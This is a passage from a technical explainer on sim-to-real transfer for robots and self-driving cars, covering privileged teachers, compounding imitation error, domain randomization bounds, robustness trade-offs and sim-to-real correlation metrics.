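| Student trained with RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Student that learns by trial and error, with no teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% |

In all three tasks, students that copied a perfect teacher did worse than students that had no teacher. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the teacher's observations, every method they compared matched the teacher or came close, so missing information seems to be the main cause of the students' poor performance.

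Their remedy is to restrict the teacher. In each round of training, the teacher acts and the simulator records what the teacher and the student would each sense in the same state. Two encoders, networks that turn observations into short codes, learn to give matching codes to the two views of one state and different codes to different states. The teacher's policy receives only the code, so anything the student cannot sense tends to drop out. Learning from reward must not alter the encoders. When it was allowed to, private information got back into the code and the student's success in Corners fell to 28%. As a check, a separate network was trained to guess the target corner from the teacher's code, and it was right 25.4% of the time, about the same as chance with four corners.

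In Corners, the student still doesn't know where the target is, but it can visit all four corners in 28 moves, within the limit of 60. Such a tour takes 16 moves on average to find the target, while an informed agent needs four. The missing information now slows the student down instead of making it fail. For a real machine, taking longer to avoid failure would often be worthwhile, although these experiments ran only in simulation.

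Driving has the same problem. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, worked in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a rule-based expert with full knowledge of the traffic teaches a student that drives from cameras and lidar, a laser scanner. They describe three mismatches:

- **Visibility.** The expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden from the student's sensors, so the student sees a car stopping for no reason.
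- **Uncertainty.** The expert knows the exact speed of every other vehicle and can leave narrow margins. A student that can only estimate those speeds copies the narrow margins.
- **Intent.** The expert has the whole route, while the student has a single point somewhere ahead. It cannot tell how to reach a point in the next lane and tends to steer straight at it, ignoring the traffic.

To reduce the mismatches, they made the expert ignore road users outside the camera's view, drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and brake for visible hazards nearby without relying on exact predictions. They also changed the student. The driving score in the table is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. Routes are about 2 km long in Longest6 v2 and about 150 m in Bench2Drive.

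| Cumulative change | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Expert restricted to what the student can sense | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Narrow layer removed from the student | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three route points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |

Restricting the expert gave the clearest gain. The student's score on long routes rose by half, even though its network and the amount of data stayed the same and the expert drove about as well as before. The gain from extra route points on Longest6 v2 is smaller than the spread between training runs and may be chance.

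Removing a narrow layer can increase a policy's capacity without making the network bigger. In this planner, a layer of 64 units came after a much wider decoder, and all the policy's information about the road had to pass through it. The layer passed on mostly the location of the next route point. Removing it and supplying the route point earlier stopped the planner from producing unusable paths when that point was far away or behind the car.

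With more data, more sensors and a larger image network, the final student scored 62 on Longest6 v2 and 95.2 on Bench2Drive. The experts score 73 and about 97. The Bench2Drive score overstates how well the student drives, because an infraction near the end of a short route loses few points. The student finished 86.8% of those routes without any infraction, compared with 96.6% for the restricted expert. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining difference largely to imitation errors building up.

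### Why small imitation errors grow

When a policy trained to imitate an expert makes a mistake, it moves away from the states the expert visited, which makes further mistakes more likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the standard analysis of this problem.

Suppose that on the expert's states the student errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each of $T$ steps, and that a bad step costs at most 1. The chance that its first error comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon$. In the worst case it never recovers, and all the remaining $T - t + 1$ steps are bad. Adding up over the possible times of the first error gives

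$$\text{extra cost} \le \epsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \frac{\epsilon T(T+1)}{2} \le \epsilon T^2$$

At 50 decisions a second, a 20-second run has 1,000 steps. Even with an error rate of one in a thousand, the sum comes to about 500 bad steps, half of the run.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects examples from the states the student reaches. The student acts, the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each of those states, and the student trains again on all the data so far. After several rounds, the student takes about $u\epsilon T$ more bad steps than the expert, where $\epsilon$ is the student's error rate on the states it visits and $u$ is the most bad steps that one error can add to the rest of the run. If the student can always recover within five steps, the same 20 seconds contain about five bad steps instead of 500.

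So the improvement depends on how well the machine can recover from a mistake. A car that drifts within its lane can steer back, which keeps $u$ small. For a humanoid that falls and can't get up, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the linear bound becomes quadratic again.

DAgger also cannot supply information that the student lacks. In experiments by Mammadov and colleagues, it raised the copying student's success from 28% to 84% in CollectHealth, but only from 12% to 15% in TunnelVision. Most of the failures in CollectHealth therefore came from situations the demonstrations had not covered, while most of those in TunnelVision came from cells the student could not see.

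### Driving logs, rare events and diminishing returns

The real driving logs that most commercial self-driving systems also learn from are very repetitive. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, assembled 8,192 hours from more than ten countries. Keeping to a lane makes up 91.8% of the data, turning 5.2% and changing lanes 3%. Only 5% comes from snow or ice. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Waymo benchmark built around safety-critical events that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. At that rate, 8,192 hours would hold less than two and a half hours of them. An average score over such a log is nearly useless for judging how a policy handles emergencies, because the policy could get every one wrong and lose less than 0.03 percentage points.

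More hours help, but less and less. Naumann and colleagues trained on ten nested datasets, each twice the size of the last. Their policy receives an image from the front camera, the car's speed and acceleration, and the intended manoeuvre, and it predicts where the car should be over the next three seconds. The error at the end of those three seconds, scaled so that it is about 1 after 16 hours of data, followed

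$$E = 0.543 + 1.358\,h^{-0.396}$$

where $h$ is the number of hours. Each doubling of the data removes 24% of the second term. At 8,192 hours that term is only 0.038, so by this formula an infinite amount of data would lower the error by less than 7%. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours and a 5% improvement about 273,000. Even these figures are probably too hopeful. An earlier fit, made on the smaller datasets, predicted that 4,793 hours would reach an accuracy that in fact took 8,192.

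The constant 0.543 applies to one network and is not a general limit on what data can do. With an image network of 24 million parameters instead of 11 million, the policy reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours of data, 63% less. An engineer who had only the smaller network's curve would conclude that more data would not help, even though part of the limit was the network's capacity.

Better predictions did not always lead to better driving. Naumann and colleagues also let their policies steer in a simulator, on two motorway scenarios with little traffic, and measured how far each car went before it left the road. The distance stopped increasing at 256 hours of training data, at around a kilometre. They attribute this partly to compounding error, which tests of single predictions cannot measure. The policies had learned from real images but were driving through simulated ones, so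 a reality gap in reverse may have contributed. But neither altering the training images to look more like the simulator's nor using a larger planning network helped.

The plateau does not always occur. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that in simulated driving, the rates of reaching the goal and of colliding mostly followed power laws in the amount of training data. Reversing was harder to judge because it is so uncommon that the results varied widely from run to run.

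### What simulation supplies cheaply

A simulator can produce rare situations on demand, so it should be able to fill gaps in training data. This works well for objects. *SimScale* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to study internet pictures of objects such as mugs and write a program that generates mugs with different heights, rims and handles. Other agents checked that the mugs were realistic and would work in the simulator. The system then adapted one human demonstration to every mug. A policy trained to copy the results had to place a pot on a cooktop, hang a mug on a stand and put a phone charger in a drawer, using a real two-armed robot and real objects it had never seen.

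The policies scored 57.6% on average, counting partial credit, with 10 generated objects and 1,000 simulated demonstrations per task. They scored over 96% on every task with 160 objects and 16,000 demonstrations. The numbers of objects and demonstrations increased together, so these results don't show which mattered more.

Policies trained on too few objects can do much worse on new ones. In a comparison of training data, one group of policies learned from 60 real demonstrations per task, which used three of the five sets of test objects. Another group learned from simulated copies and variants of just one set. Both did much worse on the test objects they had not trained on. On those objects, the policies of Dai and colleagues, which had trained on none of the test objects, outperformed the two groups by 46.0 and 35.5 percentage points, respectively.

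The variety has to be realistic. Dai and colleagues also used OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra to design objects directly. These looked more varied, but many were implausible, and policies trained on 40 of them averaged 43.4%, compared with 84.9% for policies trained on 40 of the generated and checked objects.

Demonstrations also have to be realistic. GPT-6-Astra wrote programs that completed the tasks in simulation more than 95% of the time, but policies trained on those programs' demonstrations failed almost completely on the robot. The programs paused at odd moments and often reached for an object when the wrist camera could not see it. The reaching problem resembles the visibility mismatch in CARLA, because the teacher acted on information the student did not have.

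Realistic human behaviour is much harder to generate than a realistic object such as a mug. A simulated pedestrian follows a script, a recording or a learned model of pedestrians. A recorded pedestrian walks the same path whatever the car does, so the policy gets no practice at negotiating with anyone. When Nguyen and colleagues added data from the CARLA simulator to real driving data, they used the simulator's labels for what the cameras showed but discarded the simulated expert's driving, because its style differed from that of human drivers. The policy's score rose from 85.4 to 86.4 on one benchmark of real driving and from 7.51 to 7.76, out of 10, on Waymo's. Both benchmarks grade a planned path without letting the car drive it. These modest but consistent gains come from using simulation to teach perception. Developers still depend on real logs for examples of how people behave on the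 road.

### How each limit looks to an observer

A policy with too little capacity tends to be mediocre across a class of situations, including familiar ones. For example, it takes every corner a little wide. The driving results fit this pattern. Naumann and colleagues' larger image network needed 64% less data to match the smaller one at keeping a lane, 68% less at turning and 78% less at changing lanes. The smaller network was not especially bad at any one of these tasks. Failures from low capacity occur at a steady rate, so watching the machine for a few days should give a fair idea of how much help it will need. However, the pattern is not a certain sign of low capacity. On the G1, scaling up helped most with unfamiliar movements, so a network that is too small can look like one with too little data.

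A policy trained on too little data usually performs well in familiar conditions but much worse in new ones. The K1 controller succeeded on 97.4% of clips similar to its training data but only 70.6% of ten-second segments from another collection, whose movements include falling and getting up. The CARLA student of Nguyen and colleagues scored 14.65 in a large town when its training had included that town, and 4.04 when it had not. Days of smooth running in familiar conditions are therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform in a new district or its first snow, and they may well lead a supervisor to stop paying attention.

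When a policy lacks information it needs, its failures cluster at particular places, however often the machine has been there. When Naumann and colleagues added side cameras to their policy's front one, lane keeping hardly changed, but turning and changing lanes improved by 4 to 5%. At a blind junction, an observer would see the car hesitate or make the wrong move every day. Someone standing there could resolve the uncertainty at once, but a remote assistant who sees only the car's own cameras may have to guess.

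## How simulator errors reach the real machine, and what robust training costs

A policy can have enough capacity, data and sensor information and still fail on a real machine because it was trained with the wrong physics. The simulation lemma puts an upper limit on how much a given simulator error can reduce performance, but it doesn't show where the errors come from or how they appear to someone watching the machine. Aljalbout and colleagues divide the sources into four groups: dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design.

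### From modelling error to visible symptom

In the dynamics group, contact is one of the hardest things to simulate. Real materials deform, and surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping. To save computing time, most simulators assume contact at a few points and a simple friction rule. Suppose a gripper lifts a half-kilogram bottle, which weighs 4.9 newtons, between two fingers. If each finger presses with force $F$ and the friction coefficient is $\mu$, the grip can support $2\mu F$. With a simulated $\mu$ of 0.8, a squeeze of 4 newtons can support 6.4 newtons, so a policy penalized for squeezing hard would gain no reward by squeezing harder. If the real bottle is wet and $\mu$ is 0.4, the same squeeze supports only 3.2 newtons and the bottle slips out.

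Few simulators model the battery, which also affects the robot's dynamics. A motor's maximum torque depends on the voltage it receives, and that voltage drops under load, how far depending on the battery's temperature, age and recent use. A humanoid that stands up quickly draws a large current, so its joints lose torque when they need it most. In a hypothetical case where the voltage sags from 50 to 42 volts, the available torque falls by 16%. The same robot might therefore stand up easily in the morning but fail to do so late in the shift.

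Simulators often add random noise to sensor readings, with each reading's error independent of the last. A policy with some memory can reduce this noise by averaging. If each depth reading has an independent error of about 5 mm, the average of ten is off by about 1.6 mm. Real depth cameras have errors that repeat, such as missing data at the edges of objects. If all ten readings are 5 mm too long, their average is too, and the gripper reaches 5 mm too far every time.

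Simulated motors usually produce the commanded force at once, but real motors lag, their gears have slack, and very small commands may do nothing. A policy trained with ideal motors responds to the lag by pushing harder, then overshoots and reverses, which makes the motion jerky. The Booster K1 humanoid's legs shook for this kind of reason. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a more dangerous case with a radio-controlled racing car. One policy set the wheel speed directly, and another could change it only gradually. The two did about equally well in simulation, but on the real track the policy with direct control often went more than 20 cm over the boundary and could not finish ten laps without crashing.

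System design includes protections that exist only on the real machine. For example, a software "virtual wall" stops an arm from leaving its workspace. In training, the arm moved whenever the policy commanded it to, so the wall stopping the real arm is a situation that did not occur in training, and the policy may keep repeating the command. The arm can then stay stuck in mid-air for no visible reason, perhaps until someone resets it.

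The survey by Aljalbout and colleagues lists many other sources:

| Group | What the simulator simplifies or omits | What an observer may see |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Soft objects and links that bend | Odd behaviour with anything deformable |
| Dynamics | Wear and heat | Slow decline, vibration |
| Dynamics | Motion between time steps | Long tasks gradually going wrong |
| Sensing | Texture, clutter and lighting of real rooms | Objects missed, robot lost |
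| Actuation | Filters hidden in the motor's firmware | Motion that doesn't match the command |
| Actuation | Limits of the motor's electronics | Jitter, or no movement at very low speed |
| System design | Different control frequencies | Unstable motion |
| System design | Resets to exact starting positions | Trouble with starts that training never included |

These errors appear at different times. A wrong friction value for the factory floor will probably show up in the first real trials. Battery charge, wear and temperature change over hours or months, so an acceptance test on a new, fully charged robot will miss their effects. Testing again when the battery is low, and after a few months of use, would catch more of them.

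### How training exploits a simulator's errors

Training favours behaviours that score well in simulation, and some score well only because the simulator overestimates them. Suppose every behaviour a policy might learn would score 0.80 in reality, and the simulator adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each score. On average, the best of ten behaviours will score about 0.88 in simulation and the best of a thousand about 0.96. The longer search raises the simulated score only by finding a larger error, so real performance stays at 0.80.

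Simulator errors do more damage when they favour behaviour that works poorly on the real machine. If simulated fingers can sink slightly into an object, training may settle on a grip that no real hand could hold. This may have happened with the light-bulb policy that Yu and colleagues trained by free optimisation, which did far better in simulation than on the robot.

A policy can also exploit scripted pedestrians. If they all stop for an approaching vehicle, the policy saves time by never slowing down. This kind of failure is hard for a supervisor to anticipate because the vehicle does not hesitate beforehand.

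Aljalbout and colleagues describe two defences. Designers commonly subtract reward for large or abrupt actions, because many exploits depend on them. They can also compare simulated experience with real recordings and give the simulated experience less weight where the two disagree.

### Correcting the simulator

For system identification, the fitting of a simulator to real recordings, Czechmanowski and colleagues had an expert drive their car for 36 minutes while they recorded its motion 100 times a second. They then adjusted the simulated tyres, steering and motor until runs of 85 samples stayed close to the recordings. An error too small to notice in one step can become obvious over 85. They modelled the steering lag as

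$$\dot{\delta} = \frac{\delta_{\text{ref}} - \delta}{T}$$

where $\delta$ is the steering angle, $\dot{\delta}$ its rate of change, $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ the commanded angle and $T$ a time constant fitted to the data. The wheels' response to speed commands had the same form. A policy trained without either lag averaged 6.785 seconds a lap on the real track, compared with 5.768 for one trained with both, which had learned to start steering earlier. The slower policy also strayed over the boundary less, so here the modelling error cost speed and not safety. Each policy drove 20 laps of one 17-metre track.

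For errors that no choice of parameters can fix, a learned correction adds a neural network $g$ to the simulator's prediction $f$:

$$s' = f(s,a) + g(s,a)$$

Engineers train $g$ on the differences between predicted and recorded states. In another version, the network changes the action before the simulator applies it. If a real motor delivers 90% of the commanded torque, the network learns to reduce the simulated command by 10%. He and Xu cite a drone-racing system that combined simulated training with corrections from real flights and beat human world champions. Those races tested the whole system, so they do not show how much the corrections contributed. Corrections are least reliable for motions that the recordings did not cover.

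Engineers can also recreate in simulation the scene where the machine will work. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many small, coloured, translucent blobs, fitted to photographs so that a computer can draw the scene from new viewpoints. SplatSim replaces a simulator's own graphics with images drawn this way. He and Xu report that policies trained this way succeeded in 86.25% of attempts on a real robot, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data. That is a good result for simulation, but it still leaves people with 5.5 times as many failures to deal with.

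*Splat2Act* (Ye, Jaganathan and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to areas of about 100 square metres. A person scans the area with a phone for 20 to 30 minutes, then supplies one photograph and the dimensions of each object the robot should pick up. The system renders pictures from the blobs, and a surface mesh extracted from the blobs defines what is solid in the simulator. The system finds shelves and tables automatically. A scripted planner then serves as the privileged teacher.

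Ye and colleagues started from $\pi_{0.5}$, a general-purpose policy that follows written instructions. Before this training, it failed to pick up any objects in their two test scenes. Afterwards, it succeeded in 63.9% of attempts at 12 tasks on a real robot, close to its 66.7% in simulation. Results in the rebuilt scene therefore predicted real performance well, but the policy still failed more than a third of the time. He and Xu point out that realistic images do not correct errors in simulated contact.

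### Simulators learned from video and driving logs

A world model is a learned simulator, usually a neural network, that predicts what happens next, given the current situation and an action. *Mirage2Matter* (2026) describes one built from video, which combines Gaussian blobs with a physical model. In the paper's pictures comparing several manipulation tasks, policies trained with this world model complete every task shown. This is weaker evidence than Splat2Act's success rates, because a picture of a completed task doesn't show how often the policy fails.

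Ordinary video is limited as training material for robots because it doesn't record the actions a robot would need to take and contains little information about force. DreamGen, a system that He and Xu describe, generates videos of tasks and uses a second model to infer the missing actions. Errors from either model then go into the training data. He and Xu list the physical validation of world models as an open problem.

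Driving logs can include the driver's steering and braking, so no one has to infer them. The racing simulator's designers chose its equations in advance and used such a log only to learn the parameters. They asked their driver to cover the car's whole range, including slides and wheelspin. A model fitted only to tidy driving would have had no data on how the tyres behave at the limit of grip. Ordinary road logs contain mostly tidy driving, so a simulator learned from them will tend to be least reliable in skids and near-collisions, where simulated practice would be most valuable.

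Developers can also train the policy directly on real data. RCAN, a grasping system covered by He and Xu, converts each camera image into the plain style of a simulator before passing it to the policy. It succeeded in 70% of real grasps with no real training data and in 91% after further training on 5,000 real grasps, about as well as a system that had learned from 580,000 real attempts. RCAN used simulated data first and real data afterwards, while other systems mix the two throughout training. In both cases, the real examples train the policy on effects that the simulator gets wrong.

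### Domain randomization and three slippery roads

Domain randomization leaves some of the simulator's errors in place and trains a policy to tolerate them. At the start of each simulated attempt, the computer draws new values for properties such as mass, friction, lighting and delay, without telling the policy what they are. Chen and colleagues define the ideal result as the policy with the highest average return over the whole set. For $N$ equally likely simulators, it is

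$$\pi_{\text{DR}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i^{\pi}$$

where $V_i^{\pi}$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in simulator $i$.

An invented example shows how robust training reduces performance. A car has to drive round a semicircular bend with a radius of 50 metres. The tyres hold up to a speed of $\sqrt{\mu g r}$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $r$ is the radius. The policy trains on three equally common surfaces and cannot tell them apart.

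| Surface | Friction | Highest safe speed | Time at that speed | Time at 9.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packed snow | 0.2 | 9.9 m/s | 15.9 s | 15.9 s |
| Wet road | 0.5 | 15.7 m/s | 10.0 s | 15.9 s |
| Dry road | 0.8 | 19.8 m/s | 7.9 s | 15.9 s |

Only 9.9 m/s is safe on all three surfaces. On the dry road, that speed adds about 8 seconds to the bend, doubling the time it takes. More training would not recover those seconds, because 9.9 m/s is already the best speed for a policy that has no information about the surface.

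However, maximizing the average return does not guarantee that the policy will drive at the safe speed. Suppose the designer adds a 15-second penalty for a crash. Driving at 15.7 m/s then takes 10.0 seconds plus a one-in-three chance of the penalty, for an average of 15.0 seconds, compared with 15.9 at the safe speed. The policy with the best average return would crash on packed snow every time. With a 20-second penalty, it would drive at the safe speed. Anyone relying on a randomized policy should therefore check its performance in the worst simulators as well as its average.

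Some training methods concentrate on those worst cases, or add an adversary that pushes the machine off balance. He and Xu consider the resulting caution useful when conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences. Otherwise, they think it lowers performance unnecessarily.

### What the theory guarantees

Chen and colleagues assume that one of the simulators in the set matches reality exactly. If the real friction were 0.15, lower than any value in the example, the safe speed would be 8.6 m/s and the cautious car would slide off the bend. They also assume that training finds the best possible policy for the set, so their results don't include losses from limited capacity or unfinished training.

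Another assumption is that the machine can recover. From any state, some policy must be able to reach any other state within $D$ steps on average. The assumption is reasonable for an arm that can always move back, but not for a humanoid that falls and cannot get up. When it fails, the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the task.

Their bounds apply to a task of $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, so the largest possible suboptimality is $H$. In the easier case, the simulators are separable: for any two of them, there is some state and action where their probabilities for the next state differ by a total of at least $\delta$. A policy can then identify the real environment by testing it. With $S$ possible states, the suboptimality is at most of order

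$$\frac{D N^3 \log(NH)\,\log^2(SNH/\delta)}{\delta^4}$$

This grows only with powers of the logarithm of $H$. Most of the loss comes early, while the policy is finding out where it is. If some simulators are too alike to separate, the limit is of order

$$D\sqrt{N^3 H \log(NH)}$$

As the task gets longer, the total loss now grows, but the loss per step still shrinks. No method can do much better in general. For any policy, Chen and colleagues construct a set of $N$ simulators, one of them matching reality, in which the loss is at least of order $\sqrt{DNH}$.

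A short argument connects these bounds to the definition of domain randomization. Suppose some policy, perhaps one that tests its surroundings and then acts on what it finds, loses at most $C$ in each of the $N$ simulators, so its losses total at most $NC$. Domain randomization chooses the policy with the best average return, so that policy's losses also total at most $NC$. Because no loss can be negative, its loss in the one simulator that matches reality is at most $NC$ too.

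Both bounds hold only for policies with memory, because a policy without it cannot use earlier observations. In the friction example, suppose the car drives the first 20 metres at 9.9 m/s, senses the tyres' grip, and then changes to the right speed. Ignoring acceleration time, it loses about one second on the dry road instead of eight. Over ten dry bends, a car with memory still loses only about one second in total, compared with about 80 for a car without it.

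The theorems describe how losses grow but give poor estimates of their size. For ten simulators, with $D = 10$ and the unstated constant set to 1, the bound for inseparable simulators falls below the largest possible loss only after about 1.7 million steps, or more than nine hours of continuous operation at 50 decisions a second.

When parameters can take infinitely many values, the main term of the bound is divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real machine. Making the ranges of three parameters ten times wider can make that probability a thousand times smaller. Wider ranges are more likely to include the real machine's values, but the guarantee is weaker when they do.

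### Fitting the ranges to real data

Engineers who already have recordings of the real machine can use them to choose the ranges. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analysed a method that draws the simulator's parameters $\xi$ from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and chooses both to make $n$ recorded transitions as likely as possible:

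$$\max_{m,\Sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{N}(m,\Sigma)}\big[P_{\xi}(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i)\big]$$

They proved that as the amount of data grows, the mean converges to the true parameters and the spread shrinks to zero. Like Chen and colleagues, they assume that one simulator in the family matches reality. The recordings must also include situations that reveal the parameters. If a car has only ever driven gently, many friction values fit its log equally well, and the method converges to a set of possible values instead of one.

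If no simulator in the family matches reality, the method still converges to whatever fits the recordings best, but a policy trained there is not guaranteed to work. The shrinking spread can also be a problem for a machine whose conditions change. With enough recordings from dry roads alone, the fitted friction would settle near 0.8, and the policy would be fast on dry roads but unprepared for snow. Fickinger and colleagues show where the fit ends up with unlimited data, but they do not give a minimum number of recordings. It would be sensible to keep some spread for conditions that the recordings missed.

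### The measured cost of robustness

The racing study measured the trade-off between robustness and speed. Czechmanowski and colleagues trained some policies with random tyre friction only, and others with every parameter of the car varied, including its mass and weight distribution. At the start of each simulated run, they multiplied the varied parameters by random factors centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 0, 2, 5 or 10%. Each policy drove 20 test laps. To measure safety, they added up how far the car was outside the track, and for how long.

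More variation in friction made the laps slower and reduced the off-track error. Varying every parameter had a similar effect, but overall those policies were slower than the friction-only ones and strayed further off the track. So more randomization does not always make a policy safer. The researchers chose 2% variation in friction as the best compromise. That policy's off-track error was equivalent to being 1 cm over the line for about a fifth of a second per lap.

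They attribute the slower driving to the policies' lack of memory. Without a record of recent actions, a policy could not identify which version of the car it was driving, so it had to drive cautiously enough for all of them. These results come from one small car on one track, with a motion-capture system supplying its position. A full-sized car has to estimate its own position and speed, so it would probably need a larger safety margin.

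Online adaptation can recover part of the loss by giving the policy recent history. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a robot arm that had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. An estimator network compresses recent transitions (each a state, an action and the state that followed) into a few numbers describing how the box is behaving. The policy then uses these numbers and the current state to choose an action.

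For each of three training runs per method, the robot made five attempts at every combination of three table surfaces and four differently filled boxes. The results table gives average success on the real robot.

| Training method | Box filled evenly | Box filled unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization alone | 69% | 32% |
| With an estimator trained to name the true mass, friction and so on | 71% | 33% |
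| With an estimator trained to help predict the next state | 78% | 48% |

The estimator that learned the physical parameters hardly helped, but the one that learned to predict how the box would move next clearly improved results. Even so, more than half of the attempts with unevenly filled boxes still failed. Online adaptation also needs some experience before it can work. Iannotta and colleagues suggest that policies with longer histories did slightly worse in their pendulum simulations because they spent more steps acting on incomplete information. A supervisor can therefore expect more trouble just after a machine starts a task or picks up a new load.

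### Learning safely after transfer

A policy can also keep training on the real machine, but it learns by trying actions that may be unsafe. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines two safeguards. First, training has to keep a separate measure of collisions and reached joint limits below a set level. Second, training penalizes changes to the network weights that mattered most in the randomized simulator, so that the policy does not forget its general skills while it adjusts to one machine.

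A real robot arm's success rate at grasping a box rose from 20% to 60% after 100 practice attempts, and the adapted policy caused no collisions in the final test. These figures are averages over five training runs with the box in a single position, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

In a simpler reaching task, Josifovski and colleagues compared training with and without the safety cost. Without it, the arm learned to move faster, overshot the target and hit its joint limits. With it, the arm stayed within its limits but slowed down near targets close to a limit, or avoided approaching them. The method also assumes that any change in the real machine stays within the range of the original randomization, and it cannot detect when a change falls outside that range.

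### Why a timid policy still needs people

Caution can prevent accidents but leave tasks unfinished. If a robot arm avoids a difficult target, for example, someone still has to finish the job. Whether caution reduces the need for supervision depends on how often the machine stops and how quickly a person can get it going again.

A small increase in caution can cause a large increase in stopping. Suppose a car waits to join a road where other vehicles pass at random, on average one every three seconds. If it needs a gap of length $T$ and vehicles pass at rate $\lambda$, the average wait before a suitable gap begins is

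$$\frac{e^{\lambda T} - 1 - \lambda T}{\lambda}$$

A car that accepts a gap of 6 seconds waits 13 seconds on average. A car whose training included slippery roads and sluggish motors, and that cannot detect that the road is dry, might accept only gaps of at least 12 seconds, which raises the average wait to about two and a half minutes. Traffic builds up behind it, and it may well call a remote assistant before a suitable gap appears. The two cars could have identical crash records, but the second would need far more of the assistant's time.

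## Measuring the loss before deployment

Before a machine starts work, anyone planning its supervision needs to forecast how often it will need a person. Trials on the real machine are the most direct way to do this, but they are slow and somebody has to watch them. Engineers would prefer to use simulated trials, which cost very little. They first need to know how well simulated results predict real ones, and finding that out also takes real trials.

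### Correlation between simulated and real results

The usual check is to run several policies both in the simulator and on the robot. Let $u_i$ be how far policy $i$'s simulated success rate lies above or below the average for all the policies, and $v_i$ the same for its real success rate. The sim-to-real correlation coefficient, or SRCC, is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the simulated and real rates:

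$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2 \, \sum_i v_i^2}}$$

When the correlation between simulated and real scores is near 1, policies that score better in simulation also do better in reality, and the relationship is roughly linear. Simulated scores don't help engineers choose which policy to deploy if the correlation is near 0.

In *SO-101 Bench*, four learned policies, and a language-model agent that hands its grasping to one of them, each attempted the same 45 table layouts in simulation and on a real arm. On average, they succeeded on 25.2 layouts in simulation and 15.8 on the real arm.

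| Policy | Simulated successes | Real successes | $u_i$ | $v_i$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent | 38 | 29 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 169.0 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 4.8 | 8.2 | 39.4 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 | −0.2 | −4.8 | 1.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 22 | 8 | −3.2 | −7.8 | 25.0 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 | 7 | −14.2 | −8.8 | 125.0 |

The products add up to 359.2, and the squared deviations to 398.8 and 402.8. The correlation is therefore $359.2/\sqrt{398.8 \times 402.8} = 0.90$.

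The five policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real arm, but every one succeeded less often on the real arm. Even the best policy, the agent, failed 7 times in simulation and 16 times on the real arm, so a supervisor who trusted the simulator would have had to handle more than twice as many failures as expected. The correlation does not measure this gap, because its formula subtracts each column's mean. It would still be 0.90 if every policy had succeeded five fewer times on the real arm.

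Fitting a straight line to the five pairs does not solve the problem, because five points are too few for a precise prediction. For a new policy with 36 simulated successes (80%), the line predicts 57% success in reality, with a 95% prediction interval from about 12% to 100%. Five policies are also too few to prove much about ranking, since a simulator that ordered them at random would get the order exactly right once in 120 tries on average.

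### Where the measure came from

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, introduced the coefficient to test Habitat, a simulator that had hosted a public navigation contest. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a room in three different ways, scanned the room in 3D each time and loaded the scans into Habitat. Nine navigation policies had to bring a small wheeled robot to within 20 cm of a target. Each policy made 45 runs in the room and 45 in simulation, for a total of 810 runs. The real runs took 40.5 hours.

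With settings close to the contest's, the correlation between success in simulation and success in the real world was only 0.18. Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, but real success rates varied widely. The Habitat simulator let a robot slide along a wall after hitting it, and some policies had learned to cut corners this way, which the real robot can't do because it stops when it bumps into something.

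Kadian and colleagues then tested the simulator with sliding on and off, and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The correlation was highest, at 0.844, with sliding off and no movement error. The original settings also had no movement error, so the improvement came entirely from turning sliding off. On a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the simulator ranked five of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order, down from nine.

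The researchers changed only the simulated test, keeping the same policies and real-world results. The figure of 0.844 is probably a little too high, because they chose the settings using the same nine policies and the same room.

### Offline replay error

Correlation requires several policies and many real runs. When a machine is too dangerous or expensive to run often, engineers can put a number on the replay test, which needs only a recording. Aljalbout and colleagues call this number the offline replay error. It is the average squared distance between the simulated and recorded states over $T$ steps:

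$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}}\right\|^2$$

If a simulated gripper is 1, 2, 3 and 4 mm away from its recorded position at four successive steps, the mean squared error is $(1+4+9+16)/4 = 7.5$ mm², the same as if it were about 2.7 mm away at every step.

A large replay error is strong evidence of a large reality gap, but a small one is weaker evidence of a good simulator, because the test covers only the recorded motions and no camera images. Engineers also can't calculate a failure rate from replay error alone, since an error of 2.7 mm matters far more in some tasks than in others.

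### How well simulators predict current robot policies

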